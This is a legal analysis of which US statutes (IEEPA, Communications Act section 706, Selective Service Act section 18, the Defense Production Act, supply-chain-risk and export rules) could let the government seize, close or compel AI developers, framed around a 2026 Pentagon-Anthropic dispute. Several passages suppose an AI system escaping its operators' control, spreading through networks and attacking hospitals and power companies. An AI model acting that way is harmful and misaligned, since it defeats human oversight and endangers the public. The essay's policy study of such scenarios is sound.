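The emergency is more useful if foreigners misuse an American model. If a hacking group in another country used one to attack American banks, the Treasury could freeze the group's US assets and forbid the developer to serve it. Presidents have also used the 2015 emergency to regulate American cloud companies. In January 2021, Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring those companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a plan to make them report foreign customers who were training powerful models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

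So the government could probably use this emergency to restrict foreign customers' access to a US-built model, but not to restrict its training or its use by Americans. Commerce's June order against Anthropic, which cut off foreign nationals, had much the same target and needed no emergency. IEEPA would have been riskier in one respect because, like the Trading with the Enemy Act, it exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's measures against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok partly because of that exemption, and Anthropic could have cited their rulings.

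### Section 706: taking or closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is a much stronger power because it lets the President take or close American-owned facilities, even without a foreign threat. But its triggers differ for radio and wire, which matters a great deal for data centers.

The radio power is older than the wire power and grew out of the Radio Act of 1912, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Under that law, radio licenses let the President close or seize a station in wartime or during a "public peril or disaster". Congress added the wire power in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. The committee report, GovInfo's *Powers of President*, noted that Wilson's wartime power over telephones and telegraphs was no longer in force. The committee wanted the President to have substantially the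 same control over wire as he already had over radio, but only in war or threatened war.

The current text on GovInfo keeps that distinction:

| | Radio: section 706(c) | Wire: section 706(d) |
|---|---|---|
| What the President must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; he may also act to preserve US neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
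| What else he must decide | The step is necessary for national security or defense | The same |
| What he may do | Suspend or amend federal communications rules, close stations and remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them | The same, for wire facilities |
| When the power ends | No fixed date | No later than six months after the war or threat ends; Congress may set an earlier date by concurrent resolution |

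A department that uses or controls a facility must compensate the owner. The President decides the amount, and an owner who disagrees receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section does not provide compensation if the President only closes a facility, so the owner would have to rely on the Constitution. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if the aim is to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The section lets Congress end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, but such a resolution probably has no legal force since *Chadha*.

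Sources describe the triggers differently. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says the President can take control of wire and radio facilities in wartime or a national emergency, which overstates the wire power. The federal rules on wartime use of radio frequencies, in the eCFR, describe the trigger too narrowly, referring to public peril or "other wartime emergency" where the statute has "other national emergency". A regulation cannot narrow a statute, so a President could rely on the statute's wider wording. *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, from the disaster agency FEMA, says the section applies to radio, television and cellular companies during a public peril or disaster.

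It is also unclear whether the National Emergencies Act covers every use of the radio power. A President who proclaims a "national emergency" has to cite section 706 and renew the emergency every year. If he proclaims a "public peril" instead, he could argue that the Act does not apply and that his proclamation has no expiry date. No court appears to have decided the question.

#### Data centers and the radio power

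Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, list section 706(c) among the emergency powers that the government might use to control AI. They describe it as a power to seize or shut down electronic devices, "possibly including computers, servers", but thought the government was unlikely to use it. The power might cover servers because every running server emits some radio-frequency energy, which is why the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates computers.

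The statute's wording makes it hard to argue that the President may close or take servers. He may suspend or amend rules for any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation, which probably includes servers. But he may close or take a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and a server is no use for navigation. Congress added that condition in 1951, when it was worried about signals that an enemy could use to navigate.

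The power to suspend rules would not help much either. Section 706 lets the President change the FCC's rules only in ways that the FCC itself lawfully could. He could alter the limits on interference from computers, but the FCC has no general authority over training AI models.

The President may also close any "station for radio communication" and remove its equipment. Many data centers have a satellite dish or a microwave link, which the President could probably shut down, but the data center would go on working over its cables. To reach the processors, government lawyers could argue that the whole site is a radio station and the processors are part of its equipment. That reading seems too broad, because it would also make a supermarket with Wi-Fi a radio station and its freezers radio equipment.

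The radio power is more useful for networks. Cellular towers, satellite ground stations and broadcast transmitters are plainly radio stations, and a President could close them during a public peril. Closing them might slow a dangerous AI system that was spreading through mobile phones. It would also cut off emergency calls and much of the public's access to news, and the data centers would keep running.

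#### Data centers and the wire power

The Communications Act defines wire communication to include transmission by "wire, cable, or other like connection", along with the facilities and services incidental to it. That definition easily covers the fiber-optic cables that carry most internet traffic, as well as the internet's switches and exchange points.

It is harder to say whether a whole data center fits. The case for including it is that an AI company's data center receives questions and sends answers by cable, and much of its equipment exists to handle that traffic. The power to close a facility is also not limited to telephone companies or other businesses that the FCC regulates. The case against is that a data center sits at one end of the connection, where its processors create or analyze the messages that the wire carries. Congress in 1942 was thinking of telephone and telegraph systems,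 and if every computer at the end of a cable were a wire facility, the President could close almost any office in the country.

A court would probably accept that a data center's network equipment is a wire facility, but not that its processors are. The President could still close the cables into the data center, which would stop the public from using the models there and prevent a system that had escaped its operators' control from reaching other computers from that site. The company could continue training models inside the building.

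But these powers require war or the threat of war, and a public peril is not enough. In a crisis with no foreign adversary, the President could close the cellular towers around a data center but not its cables, even though control of the cables would matter more in an AI crisis.

The conflict with Iran could help the President meet the wire trigger. He can meet it by proclaiming a "threat of war", which is easier than showing that the country is in a "time of war", and the administration could do this while still claiming that the Iran conflict is not a war. Section 706 would then not require a connection between Iran and the facility he wanted to close. He would have to consider the closure necessary for national security and defense, and he could say that about a dangerous AI system. A company would reply that Congress gave him the power to deal with the threat he had proclaimed. The text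 supports the President, but a judge might well be uneasy about using a threat from Iran to shut a data center in Texas.

According to a note in the Code on GovInfo, an executive order passes this power from the President to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy once the President has made the necessary proclamation.

### Ships

The clearest power to seize American property that needs only a declaration applies to ships. Section 56301 of Title 46 lets the Secretary of Transportation requisition a ship, taking either ownership or temporary use of it for compensation. The Secretary may do this during any national emergency the President has declared by proclamation, or when the President has proclaimed that national defense makes it advisable. The power covers ships that are owned by American citizens, registered in the United States or under construction there.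 The owner need not have refused an order, and the emergency need not have a foreign source.

Congress has never passed a matching law for data centers, so an AI company might be at risk under this law if it kept its servers on a barge, but not if it kept them in a warehouse on the dock.

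## When does refusing a defense order let the government take a plant?

Under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President can seize a company's plant only after the company has refused or failed to fill a defense order. He doesn't need a war or a declared emergency, and the company can normally keep the plant by filling the order. A shipowner, by contrast, can lose a ship in a declared emergency without having refused anything.

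### The steps from order to seizure

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, requires these steps:

1. The President determines that "prompt delivery" of certain articles or materials is in the interest of national security. Congress must already have authorized their purchase "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons program.
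2. Acting through the head of any agency, he places an order with a company whose plant, mine or other facility can produce the goods. A facility qualifies if it already produces them, or if he determines that the owner could readily convert it.
3. The government tells the company that the order comes under Section 18.
4. The company must give the order whatever precedence over other orders the President prescribes. It must fill the order within the time he sets or as soon afterward as possible.
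5. If the company refuses or fails to do this, or to supply the kind, quality or quantity ordered, the President may take "immediate possession" of any of its facilities. An agency then runs the facility to produce what the government requires.
6. The government pays "fair and just compensation" for anything the company delivered, and rent for the facility.

Two details have changed since 1948. The President originally had to consult the National Security Resources Board, but a 1953 reorganization abolished both the board and the duty to consult it. The Atomic Energy Commission no longer exists either, and the Department of Energy now runs the weapons program.

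For orders above $25 million, a 1973 amendment also requires the government to notify the Armed Services committees of both chambers and then wait 60 days of congressional session, during which the amendment lets either chamber block the order. Days when either chamber is in a longer recess do not count, so the wait can last well over two months. The one-chamber veto is probably void since *INS v. Chadha*, but the waiting period may well survive, because the Court did not object to laws that only require the executive to report a plan and wait.

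The government can take a company's plant if the company "fails" to deliver, even if it was willing to. A company or executive can be punished criminally only for "willfully" neglecting the order. The fine is up to $50,000, and an executive can also go to prison for up to three years. Even in wartime, the industrial mobilization statute in Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows a seizure only after an actual refusal.

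### Has the government ever used it?

The government appears never to have seized a plant under Section 18. It did seize plants under two earlier laws with a similar design, from 1916 and 1940. Clark's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown* decision describes how the Army's Ordnance Office took over the Smith & Wesson factory in Springfield, Massachusetts, on September 13, 1918. The company had missed deliveries under a compulsory order issued the previous week.

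In June 1941 Franklin Roosevelt seized a North American Aviation plant after a strike stopped it from filling its defense contracts. Jackson, then Attorney General, later wrote that the owners had all but consented because they could not control the situation. Congress widened the 1940 law in 1943 to deal with strikes directly. By the end of the war the government had seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times, Lawfare reports, so the obstacle was often the workforce, even where the law referred to an owner's refusal.

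Section 18 also has a separate paragraph on steel, but Truman did not use it in 1952. The paragraph lets the President, through the Secretary of Defense, require every steel producer to set aside the same share of its output for military orders, and seize the plants of a producer who "refuses". It would have been hard to apply to a strike because it omits the word "fails".

Presidents have made more use of the power to place orders. On January 8, 1991, as the United States prepared to fight Iraq, George H. W. Bush signed *Executive Order 12742*, which delegated that power to members of his cabinet. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it gave the Pentagon priority for many goods and services. The DPA, the usual basis for such orders, had lapsed the previous October, so Section 18 filled the gap. The delegation covers only placing orders, so the President still decides whether to seize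 a plant.

The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders also rest partly on Section 18. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists the Selective Service Act beside the DPA as a source of the system's authority, and Commerce updated the legal citation in the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). Refusing one of these everyday orders probably wouldn't be enough for a seizure. Their standard wording cites the Commerce regulation and not Section 18, so a company could argue that it never received the notice in step 3.

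### An order to deliver a model

Suppose that in peacetime the President orders a frontier developer to deliver a copy of its best model, without safeguards, to the Defense Department within 30 days. Hegseth may have demanded something close to this when he threatened Anthropic with the DPA, with a deadline only three days away, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

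The President could easily make the national security finding. The company might object that the model is not "exclusively" for the armed forces because it sells the same model to the public. That objection would probably fail, because "exclusively" describes the purpose for which Congress authorized the purchase. Steel also has many civilian uses, yet Clark thought the government could have ordered it under Section 18.

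A better objection is that Congress has not authorized this purchase. Its yearly defense laws fund software and AI in fairly broad terms, and a court would have to decide whether those terms authorize the purchase. Section 18 is also restricted to the military and the nuclear program, so a civilian department could not use it to obtain a model for its own safety tests.

Section 18 does not define "articles or materials", and a trained model is a file of numbers. The company could cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act means physical things and not data sent electronically. The government could respond by ordering the model on a set of hard drives. It would have more trouble ordering access to a model that stays on the company's servers, because that looks like a service, and Section 18 does not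 mention services as Title I of the DPA does. Biden's 2023 order used the DPA to make AI companies report on their training, which Lawfare notes makes it harder to argue that the DPA does not cover AI. That order would give the government little help under Section 18, because the two laws are worded differently.

So an order for a copy of an existing model might well fit Section 18. An order for a retrained model is less certain to fit, but the government could argue that it does, because the section covers goods that a facility could readily be converted to make. The President decides whether a facility meets that test.

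Retraining would also expose the company to an unusual risk, because developers cannot guarantee how a retrained model will behave. If the order specified a model that never declines a military request, and the delivered model still declined some, the company would have failed to supply the "kind or quality" ordered despite an honest attempt. The President could then seize its facilities.

Those facilities might be less useful than he expected. Many AI developers rent much of their computing power, and an Amazon data center is not clearly a facility "of" the developer that rents it. The section also doesn't let the government make the researchers keep working.

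### An order to stop training

Suppose the President believes that the developer's next model will be dangerous and orders the company to stop training it. Section 18 lets him order only a "quantity" of articles for prompt delivery, and a halt has no quantity or delivery date. Because the section does not authorize his order, he could not seize the plant if the company kept training.

The government would face several obstacles if it tried to stop training indirectly, for example by ordering so much computing work for the military that no chips were left. Computing work is again closer to a service than an article. Buying a frontier developer's whole capacity would also cost far more than $25 million, which would trigger the 60-day wait. And a Section 18 order takes precedence only over "other orders (Government or private)", while a company training a model for itself is not filling anybody's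 order. The company would have to stop training only if it needed those chips to deliver the government's order on time, and it could rent more chips instead.

The government could instead order a copy of the dangerous model. The company could comply the same day, keep the original and continue training. If it refused, the President could take its data center, and the training there would probably stop once an agency was running the site for something else. But the section allows the government to operate a plant for production, so seizing one only to shut it down would be as hard to defend as under the Title 10 statute.

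A refusal trigger suits an AI crisis badly, mainly because it was designed for a government that needs something from a company. Even if a developer is training a system that threatens the public, Section 18 does not let the government take its facilities as long as it fills its orders on time.

### Is a refusal a fair trigger?

For its original purpose, the trigger is arguably fairer than the others. A company that receives a Section 18 order knows what the government wants and can usually keep its plant by filling the order. An owner has no such choice under a law that applies as soon as war begins. The trigger also restrains a President who secretly wants the plant, because he gets only the goods if the company delivers them.

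On the other hand, the government can write an order that it expects the company to refuse. The President chooses the goods, the quantity and the deadline. If the company is late, he also determines whether it could have delivered sooner. The company also cannot hold out for a better price, because it must deliver first and settle the amount afterward.

Under a law of this kind, the government can go from order to seizure within a day. Clark's opinion mentions the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, which received a compulsory order on September 13, 1918, and lost its plant the same day. The same apparently happened to the Mosler Safe Company in Ohio. Officials may have been negotiating for months beforehand, so neither case proves that they wanted a refusal.

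Clark did not object to that speed. He cited the 1918 seizures to show how quickly Truman could have acted, and suggested that the government could have ordered steel from the mills for direct shipment to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions. Because everyone knew a strike was coming, the government would have expected the mills not to fill such an order, but Clark treated placing one as ordinary compliance with the statute.

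In 1952 the government wanted steel and would have been glad if the mills had delivered it. An order is a pretext when the government instead hopes the company will refuse so that it can take the plant. That motive is hard to prove in court, where judges are reluctant to question a President's reasons on national security.

Frontier developers are more exposed to a pretext than steelmakers were, because some of them publish what they will not let the military do with their models. A President who wanted Anthropic's facilities could have used its position on autonomous weapons to draft an order it would refuse. The company would have had a warning, but it could have kept its facilities only by supplying a product it considered unsafe. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert as saying that the government has never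 used the DPA to force a company to supply such a product, and there is no sign that it has used Section 18 to do so either.

The notice and the chance to comply still help, but they protect a company much less when the government acts in bad faith. The only fixed delay applies to orders above $25 million, and a smaller order can do just as much damage. Clark noted that the President can seize a plant even if the order would not use its full capacity, and the text lets him take any facility the company has. A developer that refused a $1 million order for one copy of a model could therefore lose its data centers without Congress hearing of the order first.

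## Which powers need no crisis at all?

The government can use some of its powers over companies without a war, an emergency or a refused order. An official only has to judge that using the power serves a purpose the statute names. Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the best known of these standing powers. In 2026 the government threatened Anthropic with Title I and used two less familiar ones against the company: a supply-chain-risk designation and export controls.

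| Power | What an official must decide | What the government may then do | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense, and the company can fill it | Make the company accept the order and fill it first | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |
| DPA allocation order | The step is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense; extra findings for market-wide control of a material | Decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and for what use | The same |
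| Supply-chain-risk designation under Title 10 | An adversary could subvert a sensitive system through the supplier, and milder measures would not do | Exclude the supplier from certain defense contracts | None |
| Export-control letter | An export carries an unacceptable risk of a use that the rules restrict | Require the company to get a license first | None |

### What Title I allows

The main provision is section 101 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. Its priorities power lets the President require a company to perform a contract ahead of all others if he "deems" the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also require a company to accept the contract if he finds the company capable of doing the work. The allocations power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions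 he considers necessary or appropriate for the same purpose.

The word "deems" leaves the judgment to the President. He doesn't have to hold a hearing, wait a set number of days or tell Congress before he places an order. Section 101 also requires agencies to write rules for using these powers "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions", so Congress expected Presidents to use them outside emergencies. He cannot order a contract of employment, so he could make an AI developer provide a service but could not force its engineers into government jobs.

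Civilian departments can use Title I too, but not Section 18 of the Selective Service Act. In March 2020, for example, Trump gave the health secretary authority over all medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19.

Agencies have far more experience with priorities than with allocations. Rozenshtein calls priority access the DPA's "workhorse" and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. During the Korean War, the government used the allocations power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military court, has found that the government has barely used that power since. One exception was the pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies to domestic needs.

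### What counts as national defense

The DPA's definition of "national defense" covers military and energy production, aid to foreign militaries and infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and anything directly related to these. It also covers protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and preparing for emergencies under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Congress widened the definition gradually. The President can now use the DPA to prepare for and recover from natural hazards and terrorist attacks as well as to equip the military (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

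An AI crisis would probably fall within this definition even without a foreign enemy. "Critical infrastructure" includes computer systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. The Stafford Act's preparedness title covers accidents and man-made events as well as storms. The DPA's statement of policy (on GovInfo) refers to "domestic or foreign threats" to the country's security.

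Suppose an American developer's system was breaking into hospitals and power companies. The President could order a cloud company to give computing power to the people tracing the attack, ahead of its commercial customers. He could also order a rival developer to provide its best model to the hospitals' defenders. He could issue both orders the same day without declaring an emergency. Title I suits this part of an AI crisis well because the government would need goods and services quickly.

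### When the extra findings apply

Section 101(b) requires the President to make two findings, but only before he uses these powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the normal market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

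The statute requires these findings only for control of general distribution, though some summaries apply them to every use of Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), for example, says that the President may not use any Title I authority without them. The history in the U.S. Code supports the narrower reading. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress kept the powers for defense production but generally ended their use over the civilian market, except in cases of shortage and hardship.

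In his pandemic order of March 18, 2020, Trump found that protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources met the section 101(b) criteria, and he authorized the health secretary to control their distribution in the civilian market. The Pentagon makes no such finding when it puts its own order for radios ahead of a company's other orders, because it is not deciding which civilians get radios.

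An order to one developer for one model would therefore need no extra finding. If the government decided which American companies could buy advanced AI chips, it would need both section 101(b) findings. It is less clear whether it would need them to ration access to AI models across the economy, because Congress added "services" to the allocations power in 1991 but left section 101(b) covering only "material". The government could argue that access to a model is a service and needs no finding. A company could reply that the DPA defines materials to include some related services.

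### What happens to a company that refuses

Under section 103, anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignored one would be in contempt. Section 18 allows the government to seize a plant after a company refuses a defense order, but Title I does not.

The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. The DPA also removes one reason to refuse, because it protects a company from liability to other customers for breaking their contracts to comply.

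Commerce's rules normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can override both exceptions. Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites on how the DPA applies to AI, thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

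### Could Title I stop a training run?

A priority order could not impose a halt because, like a Section 18 order, it requires something to be supplied. The government has a better argument under the allocations power, which comes closer to a halt power than any other part of the DPA. It covers "facilities", which could include data centers. Commerce's rules also provide for an order called a directive, which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or not to use certain facilities.

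The President might issue a directive forbidding a developer to train a particular model in its data centers. The developer would object that "allocate" means dividing up something scarce, and that the government was not sending the computing power anywhere else. Commerce's rules support the developer, because they state a policy of using allocations only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the normal economy. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt claims of vast power based on unclear statutory wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it against Trump's emergency tariffs.

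The government would have a stronger legal case if it actually needed the chips. During a large cyberattack, it could direct a developer to move its computing capacity from training to defense. The DPA's policy statement, also on GovInfo, provides for diverting facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when the government cannot meet defense needs in time by other means. Training would stop for as long as the defenders needed the machines. But if the model itself was the danger and nobody needed the chips, the directive would look like a ban on an activity, and Title I was written to manage supply.

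### The sunset

The firmest limit on Title I is its expiry date. Most of the DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it to December 11 through section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The bill began as a trade measure for African countries. The Senate passed it on August 8, and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1. Trump signed it the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs Bill to avert government shutdown before mid-term elections*.

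Congress had little time to arrange a longer renewal of the DPA. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that government funding was due to run out on the same day as the DPA and that few working days remained. After the November elections, Democrats were preparing to take over both chambers in January. The annual defense bill or the Pentagon funding bill could carry another extension, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described both as uncertain.

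If Congress misses a deadline to renew the DPA, the President loses most of Title I, even during a crisis. The DPA lapsed in October 1990, while American forces were gathering for the Gulf War. Congress did not renew it until August 17, 1991, and backdated the renewal to October 20, 1990.

According to a note in the U.S. Code, a 1975 law keeps the power over energy supplies in section 101(c) in force even if the DPA expires. To use it, the President must make separate findings, including that the goods are scarce and that the country cannot reasonably maintain or expand its energy supply without invoking section 101(c). He might be able to redirect a gas turbine meant for a data center to a public utility, but he could not use the section to demand an AI model.

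An expiry date gives Congress a regular chance to change the law. But it doesn't restrain a President between renewals, and a useful power could expire in the middle of a crisis.

### Should Title I require an emergency?

A bill before the House, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would add a crisis trigger to Title I and extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio introduced it with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

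The Congressional Research Service says that the bill would let the President use Title I only to address one of three things:

- a national emergency that he has declared;
- a natural disaster that he has declared under the Stafford Act;
- a public health emergency, as determined by the health secretary.

The bill's wording seems to do much less. The introduced text of the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) puts these conditions in section 101(b), next to the existing findings about scarcity and hardship. They would therefore apply only when the President controlled the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He could still order one company to supply one product without any emergency. The placement does not look like a mistake that the committee later fixed, because Davidson kept it in June when he offered the bill as an addition to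 the annual defense bill, in the *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The bill would also make a smaller change to orders to individual companies. It strikes "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the President would have to consider an order necessary. Courts would probably still defer to him, but a company would have a better argument against the order. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Under the bill's wording, Anthropic could have argued that Claude might be convenient for the Pentagon but was not necessary.

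The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, extendable once by up to 180 days, and raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000.

#### Would an AI crisis qualify?

Almost any serious AI crisis could meet the first condition, because the President can declare a national emergency whenever he chooses. He could then use Title I only to address that emergency. The second condition would not apply, since an AI system's attack on a power grid, for example, is not a natural disaster.

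Some AI crises might meet the condition for a public health emergency. The health secretary can declare one over a disease outbreak or a bioterrorist attack, and has some freedom to decide that one exists for other reasons. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen and released it, the outbreak would qualify. An AI system that shut down hospitals across the country might also qualify, but a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone would not.

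So even on the Congressional Research Service's broad reading, the new conditions would hardly slow a President in a crisis. They would matter more in a dispute like the one in February, when the Pentagon wanted better terms from a supplier. Trump would have had to declare an emergency over a contract, or argue that the order addressed one of the several dozen emergencies already in force. On the narrow reading, he would not have needed to do either.

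#### For and against the change

The main argument for the change is that "national defense" is now defined so broadly that it restrains the President very little. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He objects largely to subsidies, which fall under a different title of the Act, so these conditions would not resolve his complaint. But the same definition also governs compulsory orders. If the President had to declare an emergency before issuing them, he or she would at least have to identify the problem publicly, and Congress could vote to end the emergency.

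Defense buyers object to the bill on practical grounds. *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, hosted by the National Defense Industrial Association, credits priority ratings with speeding the delivery of body armor and mine-resistant vehicles, and calls the system "indispensable in times of conflict". Those examples are weak evidence against the bill, because the emergency that George W. Bush declared after September 11 was in force throughout the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An emergency requirement would do more damage in peacetime, when the government was trying to build up supplies before a crisis. On the broad reading, it would affect even routine military orders.

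A requirement that is easy to meet could also make matters worse. If a President had to declare an AI emergency to order computing power, he would gain other emergency powers he did not need, and he would have less reason to end the emergency.

Congress could keep routine priority orders for existing products as a standing power, but require an emergency or a court's approval for orders to make a new product or abandon safety restrictions. As written, H.R. 7688 does not make that distinction. It adds conditions to nationwide rationing, which governments rarely attempt, and leaves the President nearly as free as before to pressure a single company.

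### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The February dispute began over contract terms. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein explains that Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to agree or face the DPA.

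#### How strong was the DPA threat?

If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the dispute would depend on what Anthropic sells. The government could argue that the model is the product and the limits are only terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service, and that it offers nobody Claude without them. Bullock thought neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocations power arguably favors the government, because it lets the President set conditions.

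The government would have a harder time demanding a retrained model. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said that the DPA lets the government require a company to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended this. The government could argue that retraining is a service under the DPA, because the law's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

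Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, and the DPA would be a stronger basis because it expressly allows compulsion. Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that its choices in training Claude are a form of expression, a question courts have not settled.

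#### The supply-chain-risk designation

When the deadline passed on February 27, the government moved to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. The formal notice followed in early March.

Section 3252 of Title 10 defines a supply-chain risk as a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a sensitive government computer system, add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or disrupt it. Before he acts, the Defense Secretary must:

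- obtain a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief;
- determine in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
- notify the relevant committees of Congress.

He can then exclude the supplier from contracts for those systems and stop contractors from using it as a subcontractor on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, which goes much further than section 3252 allows.

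The Pentagon also relied on section 4713 of Title 41, a similar law that covers agencies across the government. An agency must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency's head can act first in an urgent case.

These laws require more detailed findings than Title I, but the findings come from officials who work for the person who wants to act. The Pentagon's positions show how little such a requirement can restrain a secretary. Within a week, the department was prepared to use either a DPA order or the designation against Anthropic. As Rozenshtein points out, the order assumes that the company's technology is so essential that the government must compel access to it, while the designation assumes that the same technology is too risky to use.

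#### What the courts did

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two designations have to be challenged in different courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation and Trump's order to federal agencies. She thought Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's position, which would violate the First Amendment. She also doubted that the statute applied, because a company that openly refuses certain uses of its product does not behave like a saboteur.

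On April 8, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the risk of interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. Neither law requires a war, but the fighting with Iran helped the government in court.

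Neither ruling finally decided whether the designations were lawful, but the injunction shows that a court can examine the motive for using a standing power when the evidence is unusually clear. Hegseth and Trump had announced their reasons in public, and a more careful official would have left Anthropic with much less evidence to show the judge. It also took the company 17 days to get the injunction, which is fast for a lawsuit, but a supplier can lose customers in that time.

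### The export-control halt of June 2026

The government got its quickest result from export controls. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's June 12 order on foreign nationals, and the halt lasted until June 30.

Since 2018, the Commerce Department has controlled exports under a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, which doesn't require a declared emergency. For most of the two decades before that, an older export law had lapsed, and Presidents kept the controls going by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and renewing it every year.

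The Commerce Department usually controls exports through general rules, but several of its rules also let it tell a single company in writing that a particular export now needs a license, without consulting the public first. Exporting without the license is illegal, and a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum prison term for defying a DPA order is one year.

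The controls also apply to people inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, Commerce treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in an American office as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. An order about exports could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

Commerce defended the order as a judgment about the risks of spreading the model, and Anthropic disputed it. Commerce may well have had a real security concern, since it is responsible for keeping dangerous technology from people who would misuse it. But the legal basis its letter gave was a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries. That rule would naturally justify cutting off a Chinese intelligence contractor, but it is hard to see how it justifies cutting off a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Commerce seems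 to have wanted to halt foreign access generally and to have used the closest rule it had.

Anthropic would have had trouble testing this in court. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law of judicial review, which lets a judge strike down an agency's action as arbitrary. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. But even if a lawsuit had moved as quickly as the one in March, the judge would have first ruled just before the halt ended.

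The weak review also makes it hard to rule out an improper motive. The June order came while the government and Anthropic were already opponents in court, so someone might suspect that it was another way to pressure the company, though the timing alone does not prove that. An official who did want to punish a developer could issue such an order without declaring anything in public, and could give only a few lines about national security as the reason.

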